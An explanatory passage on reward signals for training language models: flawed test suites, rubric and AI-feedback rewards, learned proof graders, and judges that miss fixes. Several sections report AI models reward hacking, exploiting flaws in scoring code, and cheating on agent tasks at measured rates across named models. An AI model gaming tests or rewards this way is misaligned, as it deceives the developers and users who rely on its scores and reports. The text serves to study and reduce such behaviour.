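Most programs have tests instead of proofs, and a test suite covers only some of the possible inputs. Suppose a suite passes every correct program and 5 percent of wrong ones. If 10 percent of a model's programs for a problem are correct, then out of 1,000 programs, 100 correct ones and 45 wrong ones pass. The wrong ones make up 45 of the 145 that earn a reward, or 31 percent. On harder problems the share is larger, although the tests are no worse:

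| Programs that are correct | Rewarded programs that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 1% | 83% |
| 0% | 100% |

Further training on the same tests will not remove the wrong programs that pass them. These programs receive the same reward as correct ones, so under the exact solution of the training objective, the ratio of correct to wrong programs among those that pass stays at 100 to 45. With a weak KL penalty, nearly all the failing programs disappear, and the model passes the tests almost every time but is right only 69 percent of the time, up from 10 percent originally. If extra tests catch 36 of the 45 wrong programs, the share of rewarded programs that are wrong drops to 8 percent. But the person who writes the extra tests may overlook the same inputs that the original tests missed.

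The outcome is worse if one trick passes the tests on many problems, because the policy can learn to repeat it. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that models from several developers got impossibly high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring code or the task setup. When METR's researchers asked about these strategies, the models answered that users did not want them, so the cause was not a misunderstanding of what users wanted.

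Developers can look for such flaws before training. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied past incidents in tests of AI agents and found eight recurring kinds of flaw. They turned these into a checklist for test designers and built BenchJack, a system that has coding agents search a test for ways to score well without doing the task. These tools help with flaws in the scoring, but they cannot supply a requirement that the designer never thought of, such as a limit on memory use.

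Even a complete set of tests covers only what the program does when it runs. A project's maintainers may still reject a program that passes every test, either because it duplicates existing code or because nobody else will be able to change it safely. Mokhova and colleagues found that programmers often disagree about which of two correct programs is better, which makes such objections hard to turn into an automatic check.

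### How often agents cheat

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in an average of 0.8 percent of runs across 25 scenarios. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives rates at the high end of the range, 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Two of Google's November models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated much less often than Flash, at 8.0 and 18.6 percent. Training a capable agent therefore does not inevitably lead to frequent cheating.

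Cheating rates depend heavily on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* describes CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate on CheatBench, at 11 percent, and the next-best model cheated 39 percent of the time. On Gray Swan's test, Opus 5.5's rate was 4.1 percent.

Gray Swan attributes much of this behaviour to training. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, the company wants rates very close to zero because agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day. At a rate of 0.8 percent per opportunity, an agent would have a 55 percent chance of cheating at least once in 100 independent opportunities. However, these figures describe finished models and do not show how much of the cheating came from flawed rewards.

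### A grader trained on experts' marks

Many tasks have no complete automatic check. A proof in ordinary language has no final number to compare with an answer key, and translating it into Lean can take a lot of work. Ten months after *DeepSeek-R1*, researchers at the same company therefore returned to learned rewards for reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to grade proofs, then used its grades to train a prover.

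They collected 17,503 competition problems that asked for proofs and had a model write solutions. Mathematical experts marked a sample of these. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed proof got 0. The grader learned to list the problems in a proof and then give a mark. Its reward was

$$1-|\text{grader's mark}-\text{expert's mark}|.$$

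Under this reward, a grader could give a flawed proof the right mark while reporting flaws that did not exist, because the reward did not depend on its reasons. The researchers therefore had experts mark the grader's reports as well, and trained a second grader to judge whether the reported flaws were real and justified the mark. They multiplied the first grader's reward by the second grader's score. The average quality of the reports, as measured by the second grader, then rose from 0.85 to 0.96. Because the first grader was trained to score well with the second, these figures may overstate the improvement.

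The prover had to write a proof and then grade it. Without training in self-assessment, it tended to grade its own proofs as correct even when the separate grader easily found flaws. The researchers weighted the proof's mark at 0.76 and the accuracy of the self-assessment at 0.24. The table shows the highest possible reward for each combination.

| Grader's mark for the proof | Prover gives itself 1 | Prover gives itself 0.5 | Prover gives itself 0 |
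|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

In every row, the honest self-assessment earns the most, and a good proof always earns more than an honest report of a worse one.

As the prover improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and marking by hand took longer. The researchers then had the grader examine each new proof many times and the second grader check any flaws it reported. A proof with several confirmed reports got the lowest mark given in those reports, and a proof with no confirmed flaws got 1. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic marks replaced the experts' marks. The researchers report that the automatic marks agreed well with experts' judgements.

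Repetition works well against random oversights. If one reading finds a subtle flaw 10 percent of the time, 64 independent readings will all miss it about 0.1 percent of the time. Repetition doesn't help with a flaw that the grader never detects. The prover is especially likely to make such mistakes because it started each round from the grader's weights.

Experts marked the best proofs, so the final results did not depend on the grader's scores. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, the system scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. It also solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The researchers used a lot of computing power to get these results, starting with 64 proofs per problem and 64 gradings of each proof. Every fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 gradings. For the unsolved problems, the model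 usually identified the real flaws in its attempts.

Human error enters through the experts' marks and the marking rules. The rules would settle part of the dispute over the calculus proof with the unexplained swap, since a proof with omitted details can't earn full marks. But an expert still has to decide whether an omission is minor, which earns 0.5, or a critical gap, which earns 0. If the experts misjudge which omissions are minor, the grader will learn to make the same mistake, and the prover will learn how much it can leave out.

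### Rubrics

A *rubric reward* splits a verdict into written criteria. A language model checks an output against each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that the output meets:

$$r=\frac{\sum_k w_k c_k}{\sum_k w_k},$$

where $c_k$ is 1 if the output meets criterion $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_k$ is the criterion's weight. Suppose a rubric for a database change gives three points for a backup, two for a trial on a copy, two for instructions on undoing the change and one for naming the person responsible. A plan that includes all four gets 1, even if its undo instructions would not work. A plan with working instructions but no named person gets $7/8$, or 0.875. Training would then favour the plan that can't be undone.

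The rubric's writer can correct this by requiring tested instructions. A written rubric is easier to inspect and repair than a reward model, whose criteria are encoded in its parameters. But a policy gets no reward for a quality the rubric omits, and training will often reduce that quality to improve a listed one.

A rubric may also capture little of what its source knows. In Ye and Benton's experiments, marking guides helped a weak grader far less than full written assessments did, perhaps because the assessments contained judgements that are hard to state as general criteria.

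### AI feedback

A developer can also keep the comparisons of RLHF but replace the human evaluator with a language model. Guo and colleagues used this *AI feedback* for DeepSeek's helpfulness reward. They had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compare two answers to each request, and trained the reward model on 66,000 pairs.

A judge may favour whichever answer comes first, so they asked DeepSeek-V3 about each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and averaged the verdicts. They kept only pairs with a clear winner. Averaging can't remove a preference for long answers, because reordering the answers doesn't change their length, so they also made sure that preferred and rejected answers had similar lengths across the dataset. Averaging also can't correct for mistakes that DeepSeek-V3 fails to notice, but leaving reasoning questions out of the dataset limited this risk.

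AI feedback is cheap and spares people a dull job, but people still influence it. The AI judge is trained on human writing, and often on human preferences too, so it can inherit a bias toward polished or confident answers. The developer's instructions to the judge are another source of error. For example, an instruction to prefer "complete" answers may lead the judge to reward padding in every domain at once.

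### What users notice

A model judge may also fail where it most needs help. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) took a strong model's answers to 500 difficult requests, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic. Another model planted four kinds of error in each answer, such as a reversed condition or a missing safety-critical detail, and wrote a complaint like one a user might make. Two models then revised the faulty answers, with or without the complaint. They repeated the test with 1,000 complaints from real conversations.

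| | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, larger model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors, smaller model | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real complaints, larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, smaller model | 26% | 53% |

A model judge often failed to notice when feedback had improved an answer. In cases with planted errors that the larger model fixed only when it had feedback, a strong judge preferred the fixed answer just 54.6 percent of the time. The judge could also call a tie, so this result is somewhat further from guessing than it sounds.

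The judge could recognise the errors when nothing else differed. It preferred an original answer to the same answer with a planted error at least 96 percent of the time. Two separate revisions differ in many other ways, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that the judge tended to favour changes in style, such as better formatting. Models and people alike can easily miss a small logical error among such changes.

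The judge was also less accurate on problems it had trouble solving itself. The researchers had the larger model judge pairs of revisions by the smaller one, in which only the revision made with feedback had fixed the error. The larger model chose correctly 87.7 percent of the time on problems where it could fix the error unaided, but only 72.2 percent of the time on problems where it had needed feedback itself. A developer who relies on a model to judge its own kind of output will therefore get the least reliable verdicts on the problems the model can't yet solve.

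This is good evidence of a gap in the model's judgement but only indirect evidence of what people can supply. The complaints here came from a model that had planted the error and knew the solution, whereas real users know less and are sometimes mistaken. In the test with real complaints, the judge preferred the answer that addressed the complaint in 34 percent of cases for the larger model and 54 percent for the smaller one. But the labels used to identify those answers agreed poorly with a human check (kappa 0.24). The researchers also excluded about half of the real complaints because they expressed personal wishes, such as wanting a recipe to be vegan.

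Users can give useful feedback without knowing the solution. In a smaller test with planted errors, pointing out the problem without giving a solution raised the share of fixed answers by about 6 percentage points for the larger model and 17 for the smaller one. Saying only that something was wrong raised it by about 3 and 10 points, respectively. A user who can't read the code can still report that the program crashed.
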